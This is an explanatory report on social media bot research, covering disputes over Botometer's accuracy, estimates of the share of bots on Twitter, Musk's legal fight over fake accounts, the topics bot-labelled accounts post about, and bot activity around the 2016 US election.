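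These tests show that a detector's high accuracy on a familiar dataset is a poor guide to how well it will do on new accounts. They do not measure Botometer's own error rate, because the random forests in the cross-dataset test used at most four facts about each account, such as its number of followers, while Botometer uses more than 1,000 features.

### The reply to the critics

Cresci and colleagues answered both papers in one of their own, last revised in July 2025. All six had a stake in the dispute, because two had helped develop Botometer and the other four had helped create the "earthquake" dataset. They make three main objections.

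Cresci and colleagues accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of testing Botometer against the wrong definition. Botometer is meant to detect full or partial automation, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for malicious accounts that pose as people. They counted accounts that cross-post through other apps as human, although such accounts are partly automated. Cresci and colleagues also complain that the pair published no labelling rules and treated suspended accounts inconsistently across analyses.

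The definition of a bot matters, but it can't account for most of the errors. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts in the German sample that had posted through Instagram, Facebook or a game. Counting all eight as bots would raise the sample's bot share from zero to 7 per cent. In the sample from Dunn's team, Gallwitz and Kreil separated the five partly automated accounts from the 116 that showed no automation.

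The second objection is that politicians and other public figures are unusual test subjects, because social media teams often run their accounts. An error rate for members of Congress may therefore be higher or lower than the rate for ordinary users. This is a fair criticism of the tests on known people, including Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politicians. It doesn't apply to the inspections of flagged accounts, because those accounts came from the discussions and follower lists that researchers had studied.

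The strongest objection from Cresci and colleagues is their third, that the critics condemned a whole field after testing a small part of it. Gallwitz and Kreil call social bot research "fundamentally flawed" on the evidence of one tool, and Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts. Neither group examined methods that look for coordinated groups of accounts. Cresci and colleagues add that platforms have removed malicious bots that researchers had identified, and in other cases have independently removed accounts that researchers had already flagged. So some detection works, though these removals don't show how many people a detector mislabels.

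They also think the datasets are unavoidably narrow. Bots come in botnets, and the bots in each botnet resemble one another because one operator made them. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots while most operators hide theirs. This is a reasonable defence of the people who built the datasets, but it also supports the warning by Hays and colleagues that a detector may fail on bots that were not in its training data.

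The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and they too want researchers to check a sample of labels by hand. Their reply does not refute the criticism that a bot share based on Botometer scores alone, without inspecting any accounts, is weak evidence of how many bots there were. The claim that malicious social bots hardly exist is unsupported, because neither paper includes a search for them among the accounts Botometer had labelled as human, or by any other method.

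### People mislabel accounts too

Hand-checking relies on people recognising bots, which most people are not very good at. In a 2022 online study, Kats and Sharif asked 297 users of seven social networks to classify accounts. Many struggled, and some confused bots with other things. *Duped by Bots* (Kenny and colleagues, 2022) also found that people had a limited ability to detect bots, and that those who reported more experience of social media did worse.

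Political disagreement makes people more likely to suspect that an account is a bot. *Don't Agree?* (Vierjahn, 2021) describes three online surveys by psychologists at the University of Duisburg-Essen, in which about 600 Americans looked at strongly Republican or Democratic Twitter profiles. Participants distrusted profiles that looked highly automated, but were more forgiving when the profile shared their politics. When offered bot-detection software, they mostly used it to confirm what they already thought. The effect may not be universal. *Disagree?* (Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the experiments, in which 151 people judged 24 accounts and only a subgroup showed the expected bias.

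*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025), a pair of American studies, also found partisan bias. The 452 Twitter users surveyed tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents. In an experiment with 619 participants, partisan leanings explained systematic errors in telling bots from humans.

Suspicion of the other side can sometimes help people tell bots from humans. Participants in the study by Kenny and colleagues did this better when an account's views opposed their own. A bot may therefore be most likely to pass as human among people who agree with it.

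If annotators tend to label their opponents as bots, a detector trained on those labels may do the same. Hays and colleagues point out that most datasets rely on human labels, with little evidence that the annotators were good at the task. Gallwitz and Kreil were also known sceptics when they inspected the flagged accounts, but they published the account names, so others can check their verdicts. Cresci and colleagues recommend using several independent annotators who follow the same written rules.

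### When the public suspects bots

Botometer's query logs show which accounts people suspected of being bots. Elmas analysed the logs from September 2020 to June 2023. After he removed bulk requests by researchers and scripts, about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts remained. People had checked 85 per cent of these accounts only once, so suspicion was spread widely.

The median account that people checked with Botometer was nearly four years old and had 591 followers, compared with two years and 154 followers for active Twitter accounts in general. This does not fit the popular image of a bot as a new account with few followers. Accounts that posted about politics or cryptocurrency, or that advertised something, were much more common among the checked accounts than on Twitter as a whole. People rarely checked fans of Korean pop music, who often post a great deal under invented names.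 This suggests that people react more to what an account promotes than to signs of automation. But most Botometer users probably spoke English and may have seen few of these fan accounts.

People tended to check an account while it was active. The checked accounts appeared in a 1 per cent sample of all tweets on 23.9 per cent of the days when someone first checked them, and on 16.5 per cent of other days. Elmas counted 1,859 cases in which at least five users checked the same account on one day. These cases became more common from October 2021 and surged in May 2022, after Elon Musk's claim about the share of bots. The largest was on 5 August 2022, during Musk's legal dispute with Twitter over the number of bots, when 217 users checked Musk's own account.

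Most of the accounts that people checked with Botometer did not score as likely bots. Their median score was 0.35, and only 16.5 per cent scored 0.8 or higher. For accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, the median was 0.63. Most suspicions may have been wrong, but the scores alone cannot establish this because Botometer makes errors. Some people also checked accounts they did not suspect. Of the 5,710 users who left feedback after a check, 62 per cent said the account was human, and most of those who gave a reason said it was their own account or belonged to someone they knew.

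## How many Twitter accounts are bots?

Published estimates of the share of bots on Twitter range from under 5 per cent to 66 per cent. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted. Some counted links instead of accounts, and those who counted accounts chose different groups of them.

### What to count

The widest count would cover every registered account, but only Twitter has that list. Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter’s bot problem?*, looked for a published total and found none. Outsiders can approximate the list in two ways. They can collect accounts from the stream of public tweets, of which Twitter gave developers about 1 per cent, but this misses accounts that never post. Or they can trace who follows whom, which finds silent accounts if they are connected to the rest. Both methods would miss a group of bots that never tweet and only follow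 one another.

Twitter itself used a narrower group, "monetizable daily active users". According to The Information, the company defined these as people, organisations and other accounts that logged in on a given day through the website, an app able to show advertisements, or a paid product. There were 237.8 million of them in mid-2022. The group includes people who read but never post, which lowers the bot share. It excludes dormant accounts and, if the definition is taken literally, bots that work only through the API.

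Counting tweets or links gives more weight to accounts that post more often. In most datasets, bots post more often than people, so they usually make up a larger share of tweets than of accounts.

Even with the same tweets, estimates vary with how researchers count missing accounts and which version of each profile they use. Varol took a public archive of tweets from June to August 2021 and scored the accounts that posted them with BotometerLite. Of the accounts that still existed a year later, 8.6 per cent looked like bots. But 11.3 per cent of the original accounts had disappeared, and some of those were presumably bots that Twitter had removed. Counting all the missing accounts as bots raised the share to about 20 per cent, which is probably too high because people delete their accounts too. When Varol used each profile as it was at the time of the tweet, the share was about 16.5 per cent.

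### Accounts that tweet every day

The best-known estimate, 9 to 15 per cent, comes from a 2017 study by Varol and colleagues. They monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept accounts with a profile language set to English, at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during the three months, which left about 14 million accounts. The estimate therefore applies to English-language users who tweeted about once a day or more.

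The two ends of the range come from different training data. A model trained only on bots that the Texas A&M team caught years earlier gave an estimate of 9 per cent. Models trained on accounts that volunteers labelled, which included newer and more human-like bots, gave estimates of up to 15 per cent. Each model used the threshold that best matched the labels.

The real uncertainty is larger than this range, which is not a margin of error. The team tested the older model against the volunteers' labels and weighted the results to resemble the 14 million accounts. The model agreed with the volunteers on 86 per cent of accounts, so it was wrong about 14 per cent if the volunteers were right. That error rate is about as large as the estimated share of bots. Bots mistaken for humans partly offset humans mistaken for bots, but the true share could still be well below 9 per cent. It could also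 be above 15 per cent because, as Varol and colleagues point out, very sophisticated bots may have fooled the volunteers as well.

### Twitter's own figure

Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 per cent of its monetizable daily users in the last quarter of 2021. In a court document, Twitter (2022) said its staff reviewed about 100 of these users a day, chosen at random, or about 9,000 a quarter. Several reviewers judged each account, and they could use private data as well as public posts.

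Twitter's estimate counts false or spam accounts, not all bots. It leaves out a harmless weather bot but could include an account that a person runs under a stolen name. It also covers only the accounts left after Twitter's routine clean-up, which the company said removed more than a million spam accounts a day. Twitter warned investors that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the true number could be higher.

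### Links to popular websites

The highest figure, 66 per cent, is a share of links. For *Bots in the Twittersphere*, a Pew Research Center study, Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018) collected about 1.2 million links to 2,315 popular websites, all tweeted by English-language users between 27 July and 11 September 2017. Using Botometer with a threshold of 0.43, they attributed two-thirds of the links to suspected bots.

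The share of links posted by suspected bots was 90 per cent for adult sites, 76 per cent for sports, 73 per cent for commercial products and services, 66 per cent for news and 62 per cent for celebrities. Among news sites, it was highest for aggregators, which mostly collect stories from elsewhere (89 per cent), and lower for sites with political content (57 per cent). It was 41 per cent for political sites with a mainly liberal audience and 44 per cent for those with a mainly conservative one, a difference too small to be statistically significant. For sites with a mixed or centrist audience, it was between 57 and 66 per cent.

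The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22 per cent of all links to news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted 6 per cent. Suspected bots were a minority of the 140,545 accounts in the study. Botometer had flagged roughly 40 per cent of them, an estimate inferred from the accounts Twitter later suspended. Twitter suspended 5,592 suspected bots and 1,634 other accounts, and the suspension rate was 4.6 times as high for the suspected bots.

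Even that is a large share, and some of it must be error. When Wojcik and colleagues tested thresholds on 206 accounts that other researchers had labelled, the best one classified about 78 per cent correctly. Many of the correctly flagged accounts were probably harmless, since a small website that automatically tweets its own articles counts as a bot here. The researchers did not try to separate good bots from bad ones or measure how many people saw or clicked the links.

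### Conversations about big events

Ng and Carley combined about five billion tweets by some 200 million users, collected between 2018 and 2021. The tweets were about seven events or groups of events: the coronavirus, the American campaign to reopen the economy during the pandemic, the superhero films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*, and elections in Asia, Canada and the United States. BotHunter, with a threshold of 0.70, labelled about 20 per cent of the users as bots on average. The share was highest in the conversation about the 2020 US election, at 43 per cent.

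Ng and Carley suggest that analysts use 20 per cent as a baseline for the share of accounts that are bots, and treat a higher share as a sign that bot operators are interested in an event. This comparison works only for studies that use the same tool and threshold. They note that many studies use a threshold of 0.50, which would label more accounts as bots.

Ng and Carley also point out that their result agrees with Elon Musk's claim about Twitter, but the two figures would agree only by coincidence. Musk was talking about all of Twitter's users, while Ng and Carley studied people who tweet about elections and film premieres, a small and unusually active group.

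### How the estimates fit together

| Source | Share of what | Data from | How bots were identified | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Monetizable daily users | Late 2021 | Staff looked for false or spam accounts in a random sample | Under 5% |
| Varol and colleagues | English-language accounts that tweeted about daily | From October 2015 | Early Botometer models, thresholds fitted to labels | 9–15% |
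| Varol | Accounts in a public archive of tweets | June–August 2021 | BotometerLite | 8.6–20% |
| Ng and Carley | Accounts that tweeted about seven events | 2018–2021 | BotHunter, threshold 0.70 | About 20% |
| Wojcik and colleagues | Links to popular websites | July–September 2017 | Botometer, threshold 0.43 | 66% |

These figures could all be true. Suppose 1,000 accounts log in on a given day and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, are bots. Only 200 of the accounts post regularly, and 30 of those, or 15 per cent, are bots. Over a week, each of these 30 bots posts 11 links and each of the 170 people posts one, so the bots post 330 of the 500 links, or 66 per cent. If 20 of the bots and 80 of the people join a conversation about an election, bots make up 20 per cent of the accounts in it.

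All five figures could also be wrong. Four are shares of accounts or links that an automatic tool flagged, with no correction for people it mistook for bots. The fifth depends on the judgement of Twitter's staff.

### Musk's dispute with Twitter

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. The next month he put the deal on hold over spam and fake accounts, and tweeted that their share could be "much" higher than 20 per cent, as Business Insider reported. On 8 July he tried to withdraw, saying the share was "wildly higher" than Twitter's figure of 5 per cent. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

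Using Botometer, Musk's side told the court that a third of "visible accounts" in early July might have been false or spam, and that the share among monetizable daily users was therefore at least 10 per cent. Twitter replied that the accounts Musk measured left out some of its monetizable users and included accounts that were not monetizable users, and that the tool had rated Musk's own account as a likely bot. According to the BBC's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk’s Twitter bot claims*, Kaicheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, said that the 33 per cent "doesn't mean anything" and that Musk's team had not been in touch before using the tool.

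Musk also said Twitter's sample of 100 accounts a day was far too small for a platform with more than 200 million daily users. This was a weak argument, because the precision of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. If the true share is 5 per cent, three months of sampling at that rate, or about 9,000 accounts, will usually give an estimate within half a percentage point of it.

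Musk's complaint about the reviewers was stronger, because reviewers who fail to recognise half of the fake accounts will report 5 per cent when the true figure is 10, however many accounts they look at. Musk said that Twitter refused to disclose the criteria it gave the reviewers, while Twitter said it had explained the criteria to him.

Musk's own analysts estimated much lower numbers than he did. In September a lawyer for Twitter told the court that two teams working for Musk had put the share of fake accounts at 5.3 and 11 per cent in early July, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022). Business Insider identified them as the firms CounterAction and Cyabra. CounterAction then raised its estimate from 5.3 per cent. Its report dated 18 July put spam at 10 to 14.2 per cent of monetizable accounts, depending on the method, as SecurityWeek reported.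 Its founder, Trevor Davis, said that Twitter had withheld data that would probably have revealed more.

A trial might not have settled how many accounts were bots. The merger agreement did not mention spam accounts, so Twitter argued that Musk could withdraw only if its filings contained a false statement that had seriously damaged the company. In those filings, Twitter had given an estimate and warned that it might be too low. Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022, before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on the dispute about bots. ABC 17 News noted when the deal was about to close that the public might therefore never get a close look at the evidence.

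### Bots since the takeover

In April 2022, Musk promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". The first study of the results, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), compared Botometer scores from shortly before and after the takeover and found that the scores rose after it.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, covered a longer period, from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. They collected English-language posts during randomly chosen five-minute intervals and analysed about 4.7 million posts from 3.1 million accounts. To find coordinated accounts, they looked separately for accounts that had used the same three or more hashtags in the same order, accounts that had reposted an unusual number of the same posts, and accounts that had been active in the same half-hours.

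Each method found 4,000 to 5,000 accounts. Some advertised betting on the football World Cup by putting Chinese hashtags inside nonsensical English sentences, and others posted about the war in the Ethiopian region of Tigray. The amount these accounts posted did not change significantly after the takeover, and with few exceptions neither did the number of likes and reposts they received. Coordinated accounts are not always bots, or even fake. One method also picked out the National Basketball Association's official account.

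Hickey and colleagues looked for evidence of automation by comparing the Botometer X scores of 100 random accounts from before the takeover with those of 100 from after it. The later accounts scored significantly higher. The team then repeated the test with accounts selected through randomly chosen posts, which gives more weight to busy accounts, and found no significant difference. Bot-like accounts may therefore have become more common without posting a larger share of the content. However, samples of 100 are small, and the share of accounts that are bots can rise without any new bots if people leave the platform, as many did in those months.

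Posts with "cashtags", such as $ETH for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had been declining before Musk's takeover and rose sharply after it. Accounts that used them had higher bot scores than others, but cryptocurrency also has many human enthusiasts. Together, these results give no sign of the reduction in bots that Musk had promised. The evidence that bots increased is weaker, and none of the results show what caused the changes.

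Much less is known about the years since. Ng and Carley write that Musk began a "global bot purge", which included removing large numbers of bots and charging new accounts to post. They report that BotHunter labelled 20 per cent of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, the same share as before. The purge may have made little difference to the conversations they studied, or BotHunter may mislabel a steady proportion of people as bots, which would also keep the figure steady.

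X still announces some removals, including that of a Chinese network in August 2026, but these announcements do not show how many bots remain. Before the takeover, Twitter was removing more than a million spam accounts a day, yet Twitter and Elon Musk still disagreed about whether fake accounts made up 5 per cent of its daily users or more than 10 per cent.

### What data outsiders can still obtain

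X cut off Hickey and colleagues' API access while they were still collecting data. For 2023, they had posts from only one five-minute interval a day, down from five intervals.

Researchers can now buy data instead. At the 2025 prices Ng and Carley cite, one million posts a month cost $5,000. A sample the size of Hickey and colleagues' would take five months and cost $25,000, which a well-funded team could afford. Ng and Carley's five billion tweets would take 416 years and cost $25 million.

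The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying risks to society in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a regulator have also been able to request internal data. This could be more useful for counting bots, because internal data such as login records can reveal automation more directly than public data.

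## What subjects do bots post about?

Accounts labelled as bots post about much the same subjects as people do. Most of the evidence comes from the pandemic. These accounts leaned towards news in some studies and towards political argument in others, probably in part because detection tools classified some news outlets and activists as bots.

### How researchers compare subjects

Researchers usually collect tweets that contain a chosen word or hashtag, use a tool such as Botometer to divide the accounts into bots and people, and compare what the two groups wrote. The simplest way is to count words. Many studies also use topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear in the same tweets into topics. One topic might contain "wash", "hand" and "mask". The researchers then read the words and some typical tweets, and name the topic, for example "disease prevention".

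Topic models depend partly on judgement, because researchers decide how many topics the software should look for. In *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2020) narrowed the choice to between 6 and 14 topics and settled on 12. They named one topic "COVID-19 in the US", but its typical words included "trump", "president", "toilet" and "paper", so it seems to combine politics with the rush to buy toilet paper.

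Programs compare the tone of tweets by counting words from lists of positive and negative terms. This works for millions of tweets but often misses sarcasm, so "Great, another lockdown" would probably count as positive.

### What a keyword sample leaves out

Suppose an account posts 1,000 tweets in a month, 990 about cryptocurrency and ten about COVID-19. A researcher who collects only tweets about the pandemic will see just the ten. They can learn from these which parts of the pandemic the account discussed, but not that it posted mostly about cryptocurrency.

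In *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (2020), Emilio Ferrara, one of Botometer's developers, calculated each account's COVID-19 tweets as a share of all the tweets it had ever posted. The share averaged 0.81 per cent for the 5 per cent of accounts with the highest bot scores and 0.03 per cent for the 5 per cent with the lowest. Ferrara concluded that the most bot-like accounts posted roughly 27 times more about COVID-19 than the least bot-like.

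That conclusion is misleading. The low-scoring accounts were about eight years old on average and had posted most of their 15,000 or so tweets before the virus appeared. The high-scoring accounts were about three years old and had posted about 1,600. Multiplying the percentages by those totals gives roughly 5 and 13 COVID-19 tweets per account, a much smaller difference. When Ferrara compared the top and bottom tenths of accounts, the high-scoring tenth had posted fewer English tweets about the pandemic (671,774 against 756,940).

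The subjects a study finds also depend on which tweets it collects. Shi and colleagues left out simple reposts. In Ferrara's data, these made up 80 per cent of the tweets from high-scoring accounts and 62 per cent of those from low-scoring ones, so a study that excludes reposts misses most of what bot-like accounts post.

### Politics and conspiracy theories

Ferrara analysed 43.3 million English tweets about COVID-19, posted between 21 January and 12 March 2020. He compared the 10% of accounts with the highest Botometer scores to the 10% with the lowest, rather than setting a threshold. He listed the ten most common three-word phrases in each group and kept those that appeared on only one list, then did the same with hashtags.

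The phrases and hashtags that distinguished the high-scoring accounts came partly from automatic news feeds and partly from the American far right. The far-right ones included references to the conspiracy website Infowars and to QAnon, a theory about a secret plot against President Trump. The low-scoring accounts posted more about public health. The conspiracy phrases peaked in mid-February, between two periods when people posted most about the virus, and Ferrara suspected a coordinated campaign.

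Under this method, a phrase can be distinctive of a group without being much more common there. For example, a phrase that ranked tenth among high-scoring accounts and eleventh among low-scoring ones would qualify. But Ferrara also read some of the tweets and found that the accounts behind the most popular tweets in the high-scoring group showed clear signs of automation. Hundreds of tweets followed the same template: a reference to COVID-19 news, a string of conspiracy hashtags and a link, usually to YouTube.

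A further check, based on Twitter's verified badge, is less convincing. Among accounts that had used the distinctive phrases, 9 of the 1,803 with high scores were verified, compared with 215 of the 1,037 with low scores. Ferrara reports the first proportion as 0.05 per cent and calculates that low-scoring accounts were 414 times as likely to be verified, but the correct figures are 0.5 per cent and about 42 times. Twitter also gave the badge mainly to well-known people and organisations, so an ordinary person who believed in QAnon would not have had one either.

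Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez (2022), in *Assessing the Role of Social Bots During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, also found that bots leaned towards politics, but in the opposite direction. They analysed English tweets from 16 March to 15 June 2020 with a strict Botometer threshold of 0.8. They separated "self-declared" bots, which resemble the openly automated accounts listed on Botwiki, from other bots. Each group made up 4.2 per cent of the 205,298 accounts.

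In Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez's 18-topic model, undeclared bots differed most from other accounts on the topic made up of tweets criticising Trump's handling of the pandemic. The researchers describe the undeclared bots' posts as mostly political, with a general tone of criticism and disagreement. On other topics, undeclared bots and people were close. For example, 10.4 per cent of undeclared bots and 10.7 per cent of people fell under a topic about case numbers in Africa and India, compared with 18.2 per cent of self-declared bots.

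The difference in tone was also tiny. On a scale from −1 to 1, tone averaged −0.016 for undeclared bots and 0.011 for people, while individual tweets typically differed from these averages by about 0.4. No reader would notice such a small gap, though with ten million tweets it is statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues compared tone topic by topic. They collected 195,201 tweets with the hashtag #coronavirus from 22 January, 31 January and 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Nearly nine in ten were from 11 March. Using Botometer with a threshold of 0.5, they attributed about 9 per cent of the tweets to bots. The scores below are the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, per 100 words.

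| Topic | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the US | −2.22 | −2.15 |
| Health risks | −1.79 | −1.84 |
| COVID-19 in China | −0.95 | −0.69 |
| Economic impacts | −0.28 | −0.04 |
| Disease prevention | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Impacts on public life | 1.87 | 0.24 |
| News and questions | 2.69 | 3.34 |

On the topic closest to American politics, bots and people differed by about one negative word in 1,400. The largest gap was on public life, where bots were more positive than people. Shi and colleagues' comparison of anxiety is unreliable. They report that bots expressed more anxiety than people on all four negative topics, but their table gives people the same score for anxiety as for sadness on each one, probably because of a copying error.

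The topic with the highest proportion of bot tweets was economic impacts on the first date, the outbreak in general on the second and public life on the third. Politics was more prominent in *Country Image in COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), which used Botometer on 120,000 users who had tweeted about China during the epidemic. The 4,902 accounts it labelled as bots were more likely than users in general to post about Chinese politics and the country's measures against the virus.

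### News and vaccines

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter*, collected 54,919 English tweets with the hashtag #COVID-19 from one week in January 2022. Botometer, again with a threshold of 0.5, labelled 22 per cent of the accounts as bots. The bots posted mainly news about infections, deaths and vaccine research, and typical words in their tweets were "case", "country" and "analytics". People wrote more about their own health, medical treatment and daily life. Bots and people had nearly the same distribution of positive and negative tweets.

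Another word typical of the people was "convoy", which Zhang, Song and colleagues interpret as a reference to travel between cities. It more likely refers to the convoy that Canadian truck drivers were organising that week to protest against vaccine rules, especially since Canada was among the users' main locations. If so, people were discussing a political protest while the "bots" posted case numbers.

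In *Social Bots’ Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022) studied about 255,000 English tweets posted from 11 December 2020 to 31 August 2021 with hashtags for the Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. At a threshold of 0.5, Botometer labelled 8.87 per cent of the 102,844 users as bots, and those accounts had posted 11 per cent of the tweets.

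Bots and people posted about the same subjects at the same times. In December and January, both discussed whether the vaccines worked. In March and April they discussed blood clots, and in June and July the Delta variant. In each period, the two groups shared four of their five most frequent words.

Zhang, Qi and colleagues then read tweets that contained these words, and concluded that bots were more favourable to the vaccines. They say people worried about side effects, while bots stressed that clots were rare and that the vaccines still protected against Delta. They give examples but don't count the favourable tweets from each group. Many of the examples from both groups are news headlines. One supposed bot tweet, which celebrates the vaccine as a Brexit success in reply to two other users, reads as if a person wrote it.

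The choice of hashtags may have made news more prominent in this study. Zhang, Qi and colleagues avoided the general #vaccine because it also brought in tweets about other vaccines, including pet vaccines. But a news outlet reporting on a manufacturer may be more likely to add that company's hashtag than a parent who is unsure about vaccination.

### Subjects beyond the pandemic

To find out whether bots favour politics, researchers need to apply the same detector to several subjects. In *BotPercent*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2023) combined several detectors into one tool that estimates the share of bots in a group of accounts. They examined accounts that replied to 28 well-known people in sport, entertainment, technology, politics, cryptocurrency and environmentalism between 23 and 31 December 2022. The bot share was significantly higher for cryptocurrency than for the other fields, though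 technology and politics were also generally above average.

Politics therefore stood out from sport and entertainment, but less than cryptocurrency did. The comparison covers fewer than five people per field on average, during one holiday week. Tan and colleagues also warn that their tool is more likely to label new or little-used accounts as bots, so a field with many newcomers may appear to have more bots than it does.

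Other comparisons use different measures and give different rankings. In Pew's study, suspected bots posted a larger share of the links to adult, sports and commercial sites than of the links to political news. In Ng and Carley's data, the bot share of accounts was highest for the 2020 US election.

A high bot share can also mean that few people are interested in a subject. In *The Botization of Science*, Arroyo-Machado, Herrera-Viedma and Torres-Salinas (2023) studied tweets about 3.7 million scientific papers. They looked for openly automated accounts, such as those that announce every new paper in a field, by selecting accounts that had a BotometerLite score above 0.6 and a minimum number of posts about papers. These made up 0.23 per cent of the accounts but posted 11.5 per cent of the original tweets. Their share was 39.4 per cent in mathematics and 3 per cent in the social sciences.

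Among papers that appeared on Twitter, the average mathematics paper received about five tweets and reposts, compared with about 14 for a social science paper. An automatic feed that announces each paper once therefore makes up a larger share of the tweets about mathematics, even if bot operators don't prefer the subject. The same effect could raise the bot share of tweets about any dull subject with regular news, including daily case numbers.

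Bots may also post more about a subject when it is in the news. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, reports that bot activity typically increases around controversial political events. Tan and colleagues tracked bot shares in 11 political subjects between 2012 and 2022, using 1,000 users per subject in each quarter. Immigration and healthcare had the highest average shares, at 6.89 and 6.66 per cent. The share for immigration rose in spring 2017, which Tan and colleagues link to Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. The share for abortion rose in early 2022, around the leak of a Supreme Court ruling.

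Some of these peaks could be due to chance. With 1,000 users and a bot share near 7 per cent, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way. The study made 484 quarterly estimates, so about 24 would fall outside their margins by chance, and some of those would coincide with a major political event.

### News outlets, activists and busy users

The differences between "bots" and people could come from the kinds of accounts that detectors label as bots. In *#DebateNight*, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) found that bots were more politically engaged than people during the first US presidential debate of 2016, but they warned that Botometer often identifies organisations' accounts as bots.

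A detector that mistakes activists for bots can make bots seem more political than they are. Suppose that ordinary people and real bots both devote 20 per cent of their tweets to politics, while activists devote 40 per cent. If the detector flags 40 bots and 60 prolific activists, and all post equally often, the flagged group will devote 32 per cent of its tweets to politics. Errors can also hide a real difference between bots and people if most of the wrongly flagged accounts belong to ordinary people.

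A simple explanation for much of what Zhang, Song and colleagues found is that many of the accounts they labelled as bots belonged to news organisations. These accounts had an average of 629,052 followers, against 3,788 for people. Their profiles often contained the words "news" and "world", and many used an organisation's logo. The researchers conclude instead that the bots were posing as news organisations to influence opinion, but they concede that it is very hard to tell the two apart. Bots can also concentrate on news by reposting it. In *Italian Twitter semantic network during the Covid-19 epidemic* (2021), most of the verified accounts that bots reposted belonged to news media.

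Activists might explain the political lean that Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez found. News feeds do not, because the researchers had separated out the self-declared bots, which included digital magazines, news agencies and accounts that posted official statistics. Many of the remaining "bots" described themselves as political, environmental or even military activists, and others as technology companies. The remaining "bots" posted an average of 123 tweets each in the three-month sample, nearly three times as many as people did, but that is only about one and a third a day, which an enthusiastic person could easily manage.

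The independent researcher Darius Kazemi (2020) checked some of Ferrara's high-scoring accounts by hand and described the results on Twitter. He noted that the top tenth of accounts by bot score began at only 0.44, below the most common threshold for calling an account a bot. Every account he checked with a score above 0.9 seemed to belong to an older person who used Twitter in an unfashionable way, for instance by automatically copying all their Facebook posts to it.

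Kazemi also examined accounts that volunteers had labelled as bots to train Botometer. Some belonged to people who tweeted only through the share buttons on news sites, which fill in the headline and the name of the source, so their tweets would look just like those of a news feed. About 5 per cent of the "bots" he had checked were players of one mobile game that posted their progress automatically. Accounts like these count as bots under the broad definition but have nothing to do with political manipulation.

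Kazemi's check was informal, and he did not say how many of Ferrara's accounts he had inspected. A better test would compare confirmed bots with people who post equally often. The templated conspiracy tweets that Ferrara found are harder to attribute to pensioners or news agencies, and they are the best evidence in the pandemic studies that somebody used automation to push a political message.

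## How active were bots in elections and referendums?

In published studies, the estimated share of tweets about a vote that came from bots ranges from under 1 per cent to almost a quarter. The highest estimates each rely on a single detection tool, while the lowest is based on a group of accounts that disappeared after the vote. All of these figures measure bot activity, not its effect on votes.

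### The 2016 US presidential election

The best-known figure is that bots posted about 19 per cent of the tweets about the 2016 US election. It comes from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016), by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara. They searched Twitter for 23 terms, such as #trump2016 and #imwithher, and collected 20.7 million tweets by about 2.8 million accounts. The collection covers 16 September to 21 October, with two gaps, and leaves out the last 18 days of the campaign.

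Bessi and Ferrara used BotOrNot, as Botometer was then called, to score only the 50,000 most active of 2.8 million accounts, because Twitter's limits made it impossible to score them all. With a threshold of 0.5, they labelled 7,183 of these accounts as bots, which had posted 2.3 million tweets. Assuming that bots were as common among the remaining accounts, they estimated that there were 400,000 bots (15 per cent of accounts) and 3.8 million bot tweets (19 per cent of tweets).

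That is a large assumption, because the 50,000 accounts had posted about 250 tweets each and the others about three each. Someone who tweets three times about an election may have little in common with someone who does so 250 times. The tweets that Bessi and Ferrara traced to likely bots made up 11 per cent of the total, and the true share could be close to that if the quieter accounts included few bots. BotOrNot's errors add to the uncertainty. Bessi and Ferrara checked the few hundred highest-scoring accounts for news agencies and parties, which earlier versions of the tool had often flagged. They found none, but this check would not have caught ordinary people mistaken for bots.

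Bots supported both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Bessi and Ferrara classified accounts by the hashtags they used most, and counted 1,867 bots for Trump and 590 for Clinton, about three to one. But Trump also led among the people they classified, by 15,335 to 6,522. Bots therefore made up 11 per cent of Trump's supporters and 8 per cent of Clinton's, a much smaller difference. They also counted #trump and #hillary as signs of support, although opponents use those hashtags too.

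Bots tweeted at a steadier pace than people, who tweeted in bursts. After the debates, people posted 60,000 to 80,000 tweets an hour and bots posted at most about 10,000, so bots' share of tweets fell when interest was highest.

A parallel study by Oxford University's computational propaganda project found higher numbers. Motherboard reported that the study attributed a third of pro-Trump tweets and a fifth of pro-Clinton tweets between the first two debates to bots, and found that pro-Trump bots posted seven times as much as pro-Clinton ones. If these figures cover the same days, pro-Trump tweets from bots and people combined outnumbered pro-Clinton ones by about four to one, which would account for most of the sevenfold gap.

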